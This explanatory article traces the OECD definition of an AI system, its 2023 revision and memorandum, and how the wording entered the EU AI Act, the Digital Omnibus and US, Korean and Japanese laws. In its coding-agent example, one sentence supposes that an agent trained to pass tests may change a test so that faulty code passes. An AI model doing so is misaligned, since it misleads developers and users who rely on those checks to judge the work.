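# The OECD definition of an AI system: its 2023 revision and its use in law

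## The 2019 definition and the decision to revise it

Governments use the OECD's two-sentence definition of an AI system to specify which software their rules on artificial intelligence cover. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, agreed on the definition in May 2019 and revised it in November 2023. It appears in the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a non-binding set of principles for what the OECD calls trustworthy AI. The European Union's AI Act and a Council of Europe treaty have since adopted the revised wording with some changes, so it now helps determine which companies have legal duties.

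### Why a text that binds nobody matters

The OECD dates from 1961, and much of its work is getting governments to compare policies and agree on common standards. Its Council, where member countries make joint decisions, can adopt Decisions, which are legally binding on every member that does not abstain, and Recommendations, which have no legal force. The OECD describes a Recommendation as a political commitment that the governments behind it are expected to do their best to carry out. Non-member countries can also sign up. In its five-year report on the AI Recommendation, the OECD (2024) counted 46 adherents as of December 2023: all 38 members plus Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine.

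OECD guidelines have influenced legislation before. In a flyer for its AI principles, the OECD (2019) pointed to its 1980 Privacy Guidelines, which called for limits on collecting personal data and underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia. A government that wants to regulate AI needs a definition, but experts rarely agree on one, so using wording that dozens of governments have already accepted avoids a long argument. A shared definition also helps firms that sell in several countries, because the same product counts as AI in all of them. The OECD argued in a late 2023 post that a shared definition lets the rules of different jurisdictions work together.

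*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and traced most of the official definitions back to the OECD's work. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology said in its 2023 risk-management framework that it had adapted its definition from the OECD's 2019 text and an international technical standard.

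The Council originally agreed on the definition only "for the purpose of this Recommendation", to set the scope of ten broad principles. Those principles are voluntary, so a definition that is somewhat too wide does not lead to fines. Sun and colleagues argue that open wording suits a voluntary standard but has different consequences once a binding law refers to it.

### Training, models and rules

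Machine learning is one of two broad ways to build AI systems. In machine learning, a program improves through exposure to examples, called training data, without anyone writing instructions for each case. This process is called training. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, is trained on huge amounts of text by adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next word well. Training produces an AI model, the component that turns inputs into outputs. An AI system consists of one or more models and the parts that make them usable, such as an interface.

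In a knowledge-based, or symbolic, system, people supply the knowledge, often as rules, and the program reasons from it. One example in the OECD's 2024 explainer *What is AI?* is a driving system with a rule to stop when the traffic light is red. Another is Deep Blue, the chess computer. Its engineers gave it the rules of chess so that it could make legal moves, but its good moves came largely from searching through possible continuations of the game. The two approaches can overlap. Some machine-learning methods produce a tree of logical conditions from data, so the finished program looks like a set of hand-written rules.

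"Model" is the least consistently used of these words. In 2019 the OECD's experts used it to mean an "actionable representation" of a system's surroundings, something like a map that the system consults before it acts. By 2024 the OECD was using it for the component that makes inferences from inputs to produce outputs. Sun and colleagues, who documented the shift, think it blurred the distinction between a model and a system. But the later meaning does fit current language models, which don't obviously represent anything in the way a map does.

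### From a textbook to the Council

In May 2018 the OECD committee responsible for digital policy agreed to form an expert group. The group had more than 50 members from governments, business, trade unions, universities and civil society. It met in Paris in September and November 2018, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2019, and in Dubai in February. The committee approved a draft Recommendation in March, and ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019. G20 leaders welcomed a set of principles drawn from it the following month.

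The OECD chose from the outset to define "AI system" rather than "AI" because it considered a system more tangible for policymakers. The everyday meaning of "AI" also changes over time. Most people once thought of optical character recognition, which turns images of text into editable text, as AI, but they no longer do. The OECD notes that it still uses textbook AI methods.

The experts drew the content of the definition from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. In a passage reproduced in a University at Buffalo collection of definitions, Russell and Norvig build the whole field around the design of agents, which "receive percepts from the environment and perform actions". An agent takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them according to its "agent function", which maps everything it has perceived so far to its next action.

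The expert group's model of an AI system has the same structure. According to the OECD's *How artificial intelligence works*, an AI system has sensors that collect data, an "operational logic" that interprets the data in light of given objectives, and actuators that change the environment. For example, a credit-scoring system takes in borrowers' data and some human-written rules and produces a score, which feeds into the loan decision. AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go, starts from the rules, learns by playing against itself and proposes the next move.

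In this scheme, the sensors and actuators can be people. That was a convenient way to include software that only advises, but it can oddly make staff part of the system. Sun and colleagues observe that the actuator of a credit-scoring system may be the bank employee who approves the loan. They also find a second departure from Russell and Norvig's textbook, in which only some agents have a model of the world. The expert group's definition implied that every AI system has one. This caused trouble later, because some programs learn by trial and error which actions work best without learning how their environment works. Sun and colleagues suggest that the OECD eventually stretched the meaning of "model" to include such programs.

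The group's own lengthy working definition, which the OECD published in *Scoping the OECD AI Principles*, described a machine-based system that influences its environment through recommendations, predictions or decisions. Under this definition, the system does so by perceiving an environment, turning those perceptions into models, and using the models to formulate options.

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, as ministers adopted it in 2019, defined an AI system as "a machine-based system that can, for a given set of human-defined objectives ...". A second sentence added that AI systems "are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy".

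The 2019 definition removed every reference to inputs, perception and models from the experts' working definition, so it no longer described how a system gets to its outputs. It also added the word "human-defined", where the experts had written only of "a given set of objectives". The 2023 definition dropped "human-defined" and restored the reference to input.

### The revision of 2023

Discussions on a new wording ran from November 2022 to October 2023. On 16 October, the Digital Policy Committee approved a draft in a joint session with its Working Party on AI Governance, which it had created in 2022. The committee had been responsible for the 2019 text under an earlier name. The Council adopted the new definition on 8 November 2023. The OECD then posted it on LinkedIn and was surprised to receive more comments than ever before, which led it to publish an explanation.

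The 2023 revision made several short changes to the definition. The new text allows for implicit objectives, refers to the input a system receives, adds "content" to the list of outputs, replaces "real" environments with "physical" ones, and states that some systems keep changing after release.

The official reason for the revision was technical accuracy, especially about generative AI, which produces text, images and other material. The 2019 list of outputs did not clearly cover such material. A lawmaker would not want to depend on the argument that a chatbot's poem is a long series of predictions, even though the underlying model does predict one word after another. The reference to human-defined objectives also fit poorly with a system that learns its aims from its training data. But the boom in generative AI cannot fully explain the revision, because discussions began in November 2022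 and ChatGPT appeared only on the 30th of that month. ChatGPT's success probably did more to shape the new wording and add urgency than to start the work.

A second reason was that the Council had asked for a report on the Recommendation within five years of its adoption, by May 2024. A review of how governments apply principles for AI systems needs a settled definition of an AI system, so the OECD revised the definition first. In December 2023, a month after the Council's vote, it sent the working party's delegates a questionnaire for the review.

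The third reason was that others were also writing rules, and the OECD wanted its definition to line up with work under way in the EU and Japan. It considered the update urgent enough to make before the full review. The OECD also lists "alignment with other international processes" among its reasons for changing "real" to "physical".

### How far the EU set the pace

Press coverage at the time largely treated the Council's vote as EU news. CR-online's *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence* (a notice from a German law journal) and iubenda's *OECD Updates AI Definition* (a post by a compliance software company) presented the new wording as the likely basis of the EU's AI law. Digital Watch's *OECD's updated AI definition paves the way for EU's comprehensive AI regulation* reported that the AI Act was already in its final legislative stage and that the European Parliament had turned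 to the OECD's definition in February 2023.

The EU was therefore copying a text that the OECD was still revising. According to *OECD's Revised AI Definition*, an article from late 2023, EU negotiators paused their talks on the definition until the OECD had finished, and Parliament had already tried to anticipate the result in its own version. The article repeats other reporting, so it would be weak evidence by itself. But the study by Sun and colleagues quotes the OECD's later memorandum, which similarly says the update was meant to support "broad alignment" with several processes then under way in the EU.

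The dates also suggest that the negotiations on the European law influenced the timing, at least for the end of the work. A wider revision of the Recommendation was due six months later, in May 2024, and generative AI alone was no reason to rush the definition through first. The five-year review also needed an answer, but a questionnaire could have been delayed a few weeks more easily than the final round of negotiations on a law. If the OECD had missed that round, European law might have adopted wording that the OECD was about to abandon.

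The EU's role in starting the work is harder to establish. The discussions opened about three months before the date Digital Watch gives for the Parliament's adoption of the OECD's approach. Sun and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which the OECD revised its text with the draft AI Act in mind and the EU then moved its own text towards the OECD's.

### The memorandum and what came after

The 2023 definition is compact, and several of its phrases need explaining. To explain them, the Digital Policy Committee approved a memorandum on 15 December 2023, which the OECD (2024) published on 5 March 2024. The explanatory memorandum has a lower standing than the definition. The Council adopted the definition as part of the Recommendation, whereas only the committee approved the memorandum, which accompanies the Recommendation but is not part of it. Adhering governments have made a political commitment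 to the Recommendation but not to the memorandum's examples. The memorandum is still the natural starting point for anyone who wants to know what the drafters meant.

The wider revision followed on 3 May 2024, when the Council met at ministerial level. It added passages on misinformation, misuse, and the means to override, repair or shut down systems that behave dangerously. It also simplified the definition of an AI system's life cycle and extended the definition of "AI knowledge" to cover managing risks. The definition of an AI system did not change, since the Council had revised it six months before.

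As of September 2026, the OECD's official text still has the November 2023 definition and records no revision after May 2024. The spread of AI agents, programs that carry out many-step tasks with little supervision, was an obvious reason to consider another change, but the OECD addressed agents in a working paper instead. *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (February 2026) collects the features that existing definitions attribute to agents and matches them to the elements of the 2023 definition. In a post on the paper, the OECD called the analysis "grounded in" that definition, which suggests that it regards agents as a kind of AI system and sees no need for new wording to cover them. The Recommendation requires the next report on its continued relevance within five years of its revision, so by May 2029.

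## What each phrase of the 2023 definition means

Like the 2019 definition, the 2023 definition describes a machine-based system that has objectives, produces outputs and affects its surroundings, but almost every phrase has changed. The middle column of the table, read from top to bottom, gives the full current text. The reasons for the changes come from the OECD's post on the revision and from the background notes to the OECD's official text.

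| 2019 definition | 2023 definition | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "An AI system is a machine-based system that can," | "An AI system is a machine-based system that," | No official reason. "Can" moves to a later phrase. |
| "for a given set of human-defined objectives," | "for explicit or implicit objectives," | Developers program some objectives directly, but others lie in a system's rules or come from learning. |
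| "make" | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate" | Input, which people or machines may provide, plays an important role in operating AI systems. |
| "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | The Recommendation should clearly apply to generative AI, which produces content. |
| "influencing real or virtual environments." | "that can influence physical or virtual environments." | "Real or virtual" suggested that virtual environments are not real. "Physical" also fits other international texts. |
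| "AI systems are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy." | "Different AI systems vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment." | Some systems keep changing after release. The old wording could also suggest that a single system's autonomy changes over time. |

Two of the smaller edits loosen the definition, though neither has an official explanation. "Such as" turns a closed list of outputs into a list of examples, so the definition can cover new kinds of output without being revised. "Can" now applies to the influence on the environment, so a program that produces recommendations counts even if nobody follows them.

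### Objectives

The OECD dropped "human-defined" because a human need not have formulated a system's objectives. It still holds that these objectives always trace back to a human who began the system's development, not to purposes of the machine's own. In the memorandum, the OECD distinguishes four kinds of objective, which can overlap.

Developers write some objectives directly into the system, for example as a formula that scores how well the system is doing (an objective function). The OECD's examples include game-playing programs, simple classifiers and dynamic programming, a decades-old method of solving a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones. The drafters clearly had more than recent machine learning in mind.

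In other systems, the objective is implicit in the rules. A driving system may have a rule to stop at red lights but no stated objective of obeying the law or avoiding accidents, although its designer intended both.

A language model's objectives are implicit in its training data. The model learns to imitate human writing, and its engineers may not know which objectives it picks up. A chatbot acquires more objectives through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and further training favours the kind they prefer.

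The fourth kind of objective is not fully known in advance. For example, a recommender system may start with little information about a user's preferences and gradually narrow them down from the user's reactions.

Language models show how much these categories overlap. Engineers write down a training objective, which is to predict the next word, but the OECD treats the objectives of such models as implicit because nobody programs the ultimate objective. That is reasonable, since people don't use chatbots to predict the next word.

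The phrase on objectives excludes very little software. Even a payroll program has the implicit objective of paying people the right amount. If the definition is to separate AI from other programs, it must do so mainly through the word "infers".

### Input and inference

For the OECD, input includes the data a system receives while running and the knowledge, rules and code that people put into it during development. During use, input can be a camera image, a search query or a user's prompt.

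Engineers normally use "inference" to mean the step in which a finished system turns an input into an output. The OECD's example is a neural network that recognises objects in pictures. The network applies a long formula of additions, multiplications and some other operations to the pixels to produce a label for the object.

But the phrase "infer *how to* generate outputs" suggests finding a method as well as applying it. The OECD's memorandum explains that the phrase also refers to the build phase, when a model is derived from data or other inputs. In machine learning, this happens through training. Developers of a spam filter, for instance, give a learning program thousands of emails that people have already sorted, and the program derives a model from them. The filter then runs each new email through that model.

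A reading limited to one phase would miss either the build phase, when the spam filter gets its ability to recognise spam, or the use phase, when Deep Blue found its good moves by searching. The OECD similarly notes that AI researchers see intelligence in the training of a model, while users see it when the finished system responds.

The grammar doesn't fit this reading very well. In the definition, the AI system itself infers, but during the build phase the system does not fully exist yet, and the developers' training software derives the model. A reader with only the definition might not guess that training counts as inference, so the memorandum is unusually important for this phrase.

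The memorandum is less helpful on what a model is. Sun and colleagues found that it describes an AI model in five ways, including as a component that makes inferences, a representation of something, and any function that turns inputs into outputs. They object that it sometimes treats the model as part of the system and sometimes as a description of the whole system. The broadest description keeps systems that learn by trial and error within the definition. But most software turns inputs into outputs, so under that description, using a model is a weak test of whether something is an AI system.

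### Outputs and environments

The kinds of output differ in how much they leave for a person to do. The OECD's memorandum gives the example of a driver-assist system, which might predict that a group of pixels in its camera image is a pedestrian, recommend braking, or decide to brake. The same camera and much of the same software could produce all three outputs, but the car slows down without the driver only when the system decides to brake.

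The OECD concedes that "content" is technically a subset of the other three outputs in the list, so the word clarifies the definition without broadening it.

The environment can be physical, like the road in front of the car, or virtual, like a computer game or a company's database. The OECD replaced the old word "real" with "physical", arguing that virtual environments also respond to what a system does and send it new input. The influence can also be indirect. For example, a credit score influences a loan decision even if a bank employee makes the decision. Sun and colleagues note that "influence" replaced "acting" in the OECD's diagram of an AI system.

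### Autonomy and adaptiveness

The definition's first sentence sets the conditions a system must meet, and the second only describes how AI systems vary in autonomy and in adaptiveness after deployment. The second sentence sets no minimum for either, so a system that meets the conditions is an AI system even if it has very little autonomy or never changes after release.

Autonomy would make a poor test of whether a system is AI. The OECD defines it as the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement, once humans have delegated a task to it. A thermostat can run for years without human involvement, yet people don't usually call it AI. A program that marks possible tumours on scans has little autonomy if a doctor checks every result, but most people would call it AI.

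The OECD wanted to rule out the reading that a single system's autonomy changes over time, but AI agents have since made that reading more natural. A user can require an agent to ask permission for every command in the morning and let it run unattended in the afternoon. This change doesn't affect whether the agent is an AI system, but a law that attached duties to a level of autonomy would have to specify which setting counts.

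Adaptiveness usually concerns machine-learning systems whose models continue to change after initial development. The OECD's examples are speech recognition that adjusts to a person's voice and a personalised music recommender. Developers can train a system once, at intervals or continually, and further training may give it abilities they did not foresee.

The definition refers to adaptiveness "after deployment", but in the memorandum the OECD also counts adaptation before deployment. Adaptation before deployment is hard to distinguish from ordinary training, so on the wider reading nearly every machine-learning system is adaptive. The narrower reading is more useful, and it follows the text the Council adopted.

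It is also the reading that matters for safety, because if a system changes after release, the results of earlier tests may no longer apply. The OECD points out that a developer would need assurances about every future version of the system, whatever data it receives, which is much harder than testing a system that stays the same. Automatic tests at each update can help, for example by checking that a system certified as fair has not become biased.

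### A coding agent, element by element

A coding agent such as Claude Code combines a language model with software that lets the model open files, run commands and read the results. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), such agents typically write code, run tests, fix errors, save changes to a repository (a project's shared store of code) and install new versions on a test server. Suppose a developer at an online shop types, "Our checkout sometimes charges customers twice. Fix it."

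The agent is machine-based because it is software running on computers. The developer's request states an objective, but it doesn't fit neatly into the memorandum's category of explicit objectives, which the people who built the agent encode in the system. The OECD also lists user prompts as an example of input. The simplest answer is that a prompt can be an input that contains an objective.

To fix the checkout, the agent may first try to reproduce the double charge, then write a test that detects it, then install missing software. Nobody wrote these steps down as goals. The OECD accepts in the memorandum that some systems develop implicit sub-objectives like these and sometimes set objectives for other systems, as when an agent passes part of a job to a second agent.

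Sub-objectives can also go wrong. If training rewarded the model for passing tests, the agent may change the test so that faulty code passes. The 2019 definition could probably have covered all of this, because a human defined the overall task, but the 2023 definition makes that argument unnecessary.

The agent's input consists of the request, the shop's code and the messages its own commands produce. It infers how to generate outputs in both the build phase and the use phase. Training produced the model in the build phase. In the use phase, the model generates the next command from everything it has received so far. The result of that command becomes new input, and the cycle repeats until the agent stops.

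A coding agent fixing a fault in a shop's software can produce every type of output on the OECD's list. It predicts which file contains the fault and writes new code, which is content. It may recommend the change to a colleague for approval, or decide to install it. The repository and the shop's servers are virtual environments, so influencing them is enough to satisfy this part of the definition, whether or not the change affects customers' money.

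Nannini and colleagues checked agents against the EU's nearly identical wording and concluded that an agent meets every element. Their reading of adaptiveness covers learning from material in the current session, accumulating memory, and adjusting to feedback. This is generous, because the agent's underlying model usually stays the same between sessions, and the OECD mostly associates adaptiveness with models that change. But an agent that saved a note last week about the shop's unreliable tests will behave differently this week. For safety purposes the generous reading seems right, because a change in either the model or the agent's memory can make pre-release tests out of date.

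In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) object to treating autonomy as a matter of levels. They argue that an agent differs from a chatbot in structure because it runs in a loop and has access to tools. By their account, a very advanced model that only writes text has no agency, while an older, smaller model with permission to change a database has a great deal.

They are right that a model's sophistication is a poor guide to what an agent can do. But the OECD defines systems, and the loop and the tools are parts of the system. Human supervision also varies in degree, even for a program that runs in a loop. Their objection is stronger against using the definition's last sentence to identify agents, because that sentence doesn't mention tools or loops.

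### What the OECD has done about agents

The OECD reviewed 18 sources for its February 2026 paper on agents, according to *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, an article in the marketing trade publication PPC Land. All 18 mention objectives and outputs, but only four mention data or input. Inference, the part of the OECD definition that does most to separate AI from other software, comes up often, but many sources leave it implicit.

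The OECD also distinguishes "AI agent" from "agentic AI", which companies often use interchangeably. Its post about the paper, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, describes an AI agent as a system that perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy, using tools as needed. "Agentic AI" generally means several coordinated agents that divide up a complex task and work on it for longer with little supervision. By these definitions, the coding agent becomes part of agentic AI when it shares the job with other agents.

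Osmond and Jego reject a similar distinction drawn by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's institutions, because a single agent with tools already acts on its own. Both kinds are AI systems under the 2023 definition, whoever is right.

According to PPC Land, the paper includes a scale of autonomy in action. At the lowest level, the system recommends and a human decides whether to act. At the next level, the system acts only if a human approves. Above that, it acts unless a human stops it, and at the highest level it acts without any human involvement. The paper also distinguishes autonomy from agency, which involves forming goals and reasoning over the long term. It gives the thermostat as one example of autonomy without agency.

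In September 2026 the OECD followed this with *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026), an interview study of how organisations build, use and govern agents. A Korean summary, *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황* (2026), reports that none of the 25 organisations gave its agents unrestricted autonomy. They commonly limited the agents' tasks and required human approval for irreversible actions, such as making payments or deleting data.

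The sample is small, and nine of the organisations were Japanese. The OECD contacted 74 organisations, and those that agreed to talk may be more careful than the rest. Still, the interviews suggest that organisations often set the level of autonomy separately for each action. The same agent may be free to read files but need permission to spend money, so a single level for the whole system would not describe it accurately.

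### What the OECD left to others

The 2023 definition is broad on purpose. The OECD describes it as covering systems "ranging from simple to complex" and sees a continuum between AI and other software. It also warns that a simple system can still be risky, although its safety may be easier to demonstrate.

The definition deliberately leaves out liability. If the coding agent installs a bad repair and the shop charges its customers three times, the definition establishes that an AI system was involved, but not whether the shop, the developer or the agent's maker should pay. The OECD holds that responsibility ultimately rests with humans and that each jurisdiction makes its own rules about it. Sun and colleagues expect problems when a binding law borrows the OECD's terms, and leaving out liability adds to them because such a law has to divide duties between companies.

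The OECD also accepts that a definition this wide may need additional criteria in particular contexts. Those criteria could concern the technique, since machine learning raises specific problems of bias and explainability, or the use, since a decision about public benefits can matter more than most decisions. A legislature that copies the two-sentence definition and imposes the same duties on every system it covers is therefore applying it less selectively than the OECD advised.

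## How the wording entered the EU AI Act and other laws

The definition in the EU's AI Act is very close to the OECD's. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the Act in April 2021, when the OECD's 2019 definition was still current. The proposal used most of that definition and added a list of techniques, which negotiators later removed.

### The Commission's list of techniques

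*Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), a working document with comments from three governments, reproduces the Commission's definition of an AI system as "software that is developed with one or more of the techniques and approaches" in Annex I and that can produce outputs for human-defined objectives. The Commission listed "content" first among those outputs, more than two years before the OECD added the word to its definition.

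Annex I listed three groups of techniques. The first was machine learning, the second was logic- and knowledge-based methods such as expert systems, and the third was "Statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods". Bayesian estimation is a way of updating an estimate as data come in. The Commission wanted the definition itself to stay neutral between technologies, and expected companies to be able to tell from the annex whether the law covered their systems. It also reserved the power to update the list by delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless Parliament or the national governments object.

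Most of the problems came from the third group. Under the 2021 text, a spreadsheet that fits a straight line to last year's sales to predict next month's was an AI system, because it uses a statistical approach and a person has defined its objective. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026) recounts that critics mainly objected that the list covered a great deal of conventional software. Other scholars in the same survey worried that a list would miss techniques not yet invented, or that the Commission could not update it fast enough.

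### Why the list went

The Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states vote on laws, settled its position in December 2022. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) gives the official reason for narrowing the definition, which was to provide "sufficiently clear criteria for distinguishing AI from more classical software systems". Ministers deleted Annex I and the Commission's power to amend it. In their version, an AI system "infers how to achieve a given set of objectives" using machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, or both.

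The third group of techniques was no longer listed separately, but much of it moved to the recitals, the explanatory passages in a law's preamble, which the Council added to describe the two remaining families. One recital listed logistic regression (a standard statistical method for estimating probabilities), Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation as examples of machine learning. Another recital narrowed the scope more than removing the third group did, because it excluded systems that only execute rules written by people.

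The dispute was also about who would control the definition. The Council's text allowed the techniques to be specified in more detail through implementing acts rather than delegated acts. The Commission adopts implementing acts with a committee of national representatives. In the same document's section on general-purpose AI, the Council explains that implementing acts leave the member states "the final say". It probably had the same reason here, since changing the list of techniques could change which companies had to obey the law.

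Autonomy also entered the main text at this stage. In one revision, the Council of the EU replaced "a certain level" of autonomy with "elements" of autonomy "for reasons of clarity and precision". It's hard to see how this made the text clearer, since both phrases imply a threshold without giving one.

### Parliament's version and the final text

The European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its summary of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The position's definition of an AI system named no techniques. GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, and the National Law Review's *European Parliament Agrees on Position on the AI Act* both described the definition as aligned with the OECD's.

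Parliament's draft only partly matched the OECD definition at the time. It referred to "explicit or implicit objectives", while the OECD's official text still said "human-defined". Parliament's draft did not include the verb "infers", so it covered any machine-based system with some autonomy that generated outputs influencing its surroundings. It probably did less than any other EU draft to separate AI from ordinary software.

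Negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023, a month after the OECD's vote. The table shows what each version contributed.

| | Commission, 2021 | Council of the EU, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Article 3(1), 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "software" | "a system" | "a machine-based system" | "a machine-based system" |
| Techniques | Any in Annex I | Machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, or both | None named | None named |
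| Autonomy | In a recital only | "elements of autonomy" | "varying levels of autonomy" | "varying levels of autonomy" |
| Adaptiveness | Absent | Absent | Absent | Optional |
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "a given set" | "explicit or implicit" | "explicit or implicit" |
| Defining ability | Generates outputs | Infers how to achieve objectives | Generates outputs | Infers how to generate outputs |
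| "Content" as an output | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Some of the wording shared by the EU and OECD definitions appeared in EU drafts before the OECD revised its definition in 2023. "Content" appeared in an EU draft in 2021, and "infers" in another in late 2022, just as the OECD's discussions were opening. However, the OECD's own experts had written of "model inference" in 2019, and the European Parliament's reference to "implicit" objectives probably came from the OECD's unfinished draft.

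Trincado Castán (2024) argues in *The legal concept of artificial intelligence* that laws need precise definitions, especially for concepts that determine a regulation's scope. By that standard, dropping the list of techniques in Annex I had a drawback. Companies could have checked their systems against the list, but now they have to interpret the word "infers".

### Article 3(1) and the 2023 definition, word by word

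The Act has been in force since 1 August 2024, and Article 3 has applied since 2 February 2025. Article 3(1) repeats 29 consecutive words of the OECD's 2023 definition, from "for explicit or implicit objectives" to "virtual environments". The only substantive differences concern the OECD's second sentence, on autonomy and adaptiveness.

The EU AI Act puts autonomy and adaptiveness, which the OECD covers in a second sentence, into the main clause of its definition, ahead of the objectives. It describes an AI system as "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", a phrase from the 2019 definition that the OECD had just removed as misleading. Autonomy is grammatically a condition in Article 3(1), unlike in the OECD's text, so a system without any autonomy falls outside the law.

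Very little software fails the autonomy condition. The phrase "varying levels" sets no minimum, and recital 12 requires only some independence from human involvement, which a payroll program running unattended overnight has. Poretschkin observes that textbooks often tie autonomy to learning from experience, whereas the Act's notion is closer to automation, and concludes that autonomy plays only a secondary role in identifying AI.

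The old phrase, "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", has one accidental advantage in that it suits agents whose users can change the level of supervision. "Designed" refers to what the maker built, so a customer who supervises the agent closely does not take it outside the definition by doing so.

The EU made a smaller change to the wording on adaptiveness. Under the Act, a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so adaptiveness is not required. The OECD's wording has the same effect, but the EU's "may" makes it harder for a company to argue that its model is exempt because it stopped learning before it went on sale.

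Meeting the definition does not by itself bring many duties. The Act's heaviest requirements apply to high-risk systems, which are classified mostly by their purpose. Annex III of the final Act lists sensitive uses such as credit scoring, and Annex I, which no longer concerns techniques, lists product-safety laws. The legislators therefore added further criteria to a wide definition, as the OECD advises. But the Act's prohibitions can apply to any AI system, and so could its original duty to ensure that staff have enough knowledge of AI.

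### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the Act. The result was *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), generally known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament and the Council signed it on 8 July 2026, and it took effect on 27 July.

The amendment to the EU AI Act leaves the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) unchanged. Within Article 3, it rewrites only the definition of a "safety component" and adds definitions of small and medium-sized companies. The new wording on safety components narrows the high-risk category, because such a component can make a product's AI high-risk. According to the recitals, software meant solely for convenience, user assistance or better performance has no safety function, but a component whose failure endangers people still counts as a safety component.

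They also postponed the high-risk duties:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the laws in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The reason was that technical standards were late, and so were many of the national authorities that should enforce the rules. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for Parliament, the Commission first wanted the duties to begin once standards were available, with these dates as the latest possible start. The final text fixes the dates instead. Systems already on the market before then generally stay exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

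The Omnibus also softened the duty on staff knowledge of AI, so companies must now take measures to support a sufficient level rather than ensure it. The Commission had proposed lifting the duty from companies altogether. Niestadt reports that the Commission expected this to save businesses €222.75 million a year, over half of the savings it forecast from the whole package. The figure gives some idea of how much even a mild duty costs when it applies to everything the definition covers.

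A list of techniques has now returned in a new Annex XIV. It sorts AI systems into symbolic AI and expert systems (together with systems based on search and optimisation), several kinds of machine learning, generative AI, and emerging technologies "including Agentic AI". Independent testing organisations must check some high-risk products before they go on sale, and the annex's codes show which kinds of AI each organisation is competent to assess. The Commission may update the list by delegated act, a power it failed to get for the original Annex I. This use of a list is much safer because omitting a technique doesn't take a product outside the law.

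### Other laws that borrowed the wording

The Council of Europe, a 46-country human-rights organisation separate from the EU, followed the OECD wording most closely in its Framework Convention on AI. American state legislatures adapted it more freely. Examples include Colorado's SB 24-205, on discrimination in important decisions about people; Texas's HB 149, which bans certain harmful uses; and California's AB 2885, which sets a general definition, and SB 53, a safety law for the most powerful models. The federal National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which coordinates research, still follows the 2019 definition. South Korea's AI Basic Act and Japan's 2025 AI law both begin their definitions with human abilities, but only the Korean act then uses the OECD's formula.

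The table compares the texts as their makers first adopted them.

| Law and status | What it copied | What it cut, added or changed | Effect on scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe Framework Convention; open for signature since 5 September 2024, needs five ratifications to take effect | Both sentences of the 2023 definition | "May influence" for "can influence" | Practically none |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act; in force since 22 January 2026 | Inference, most outputs, autonomy and adaptiveness | Omits input and content; adds that the system must be based on AI, meaning the electronic realisation of abilities such as learning and reasoning | Adds a second, vaguer test |
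| Colorado, SB 24-205; signed May 2024, start postponed in 2025 to 30 June 2026 | Nearly all of the first sentence | Omits autonomy and adaptiveness | Slightly wider than the EU's |
| Texas, HB 149; in force since 1 January 2026 | The same as Colorado | The same as Colorado | The same as Colorado |
| California, AB 2885; in force since 1 January 2025 | Objectives, input, inference and environments | Defines "artificial intelligence"; omits the examples of outputs; makes autonomy part of the main clause | Any kind of output can count |
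| California, SB 53; in force since 1 January 2026 | The same as AB 2885 | Uses the wording to define an "artificial intelligence model" | A computing threshold sets the real limit |
| US National AI Initiative Act of 2020; law since 1 January 2021 | The first sentence of the 2019 definition | Replaces the sentence on autonomy with one on perception, models and inference | Objectives must be human-defined |
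| Japan, 2025 AI law; fully in force since 1 September 2025 | No OECD formula | Defines technology that artificially replaces human cognition, inference and judgement | Broad and imprecise |

Colorado's entry calls for the most caution because the legislature had already changed the law's starting date once before any duties applied. Anyone relying on the 2024 text should check for later amendments.

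Colorado and Texas have almost the same definition but very different laws. Colorado's 2024 text put duties on developers and users of systems that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Texas mostly prohibits developing or using AI with certain intentions, such as encouraging people to harm themselves. Whether a borderline program counts as an AI system therefore matters to a Colorado lender but rarely to a Texan firm with no such intentions.

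US federal law still uses the part of the 2019 definition that the OECD later found too narrow. When Congress copied that part, it also restored the passage on perception, models and inference from the experts' working definition, so federal law mentioned inference almost three years before the OECD's own definition did. Later federal orders refer back to this text, so its age affects more than research coordination.

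Vague wording is less of a problem in Japan because its law is mainly a framework for promoting AI and contains no penalties. South Korea's law imposes duties, some backed by fines, so its double test could matter more. A company could concede that its software infers recommendations but dispute that it realises a human intellectual ability.

### Systems and models

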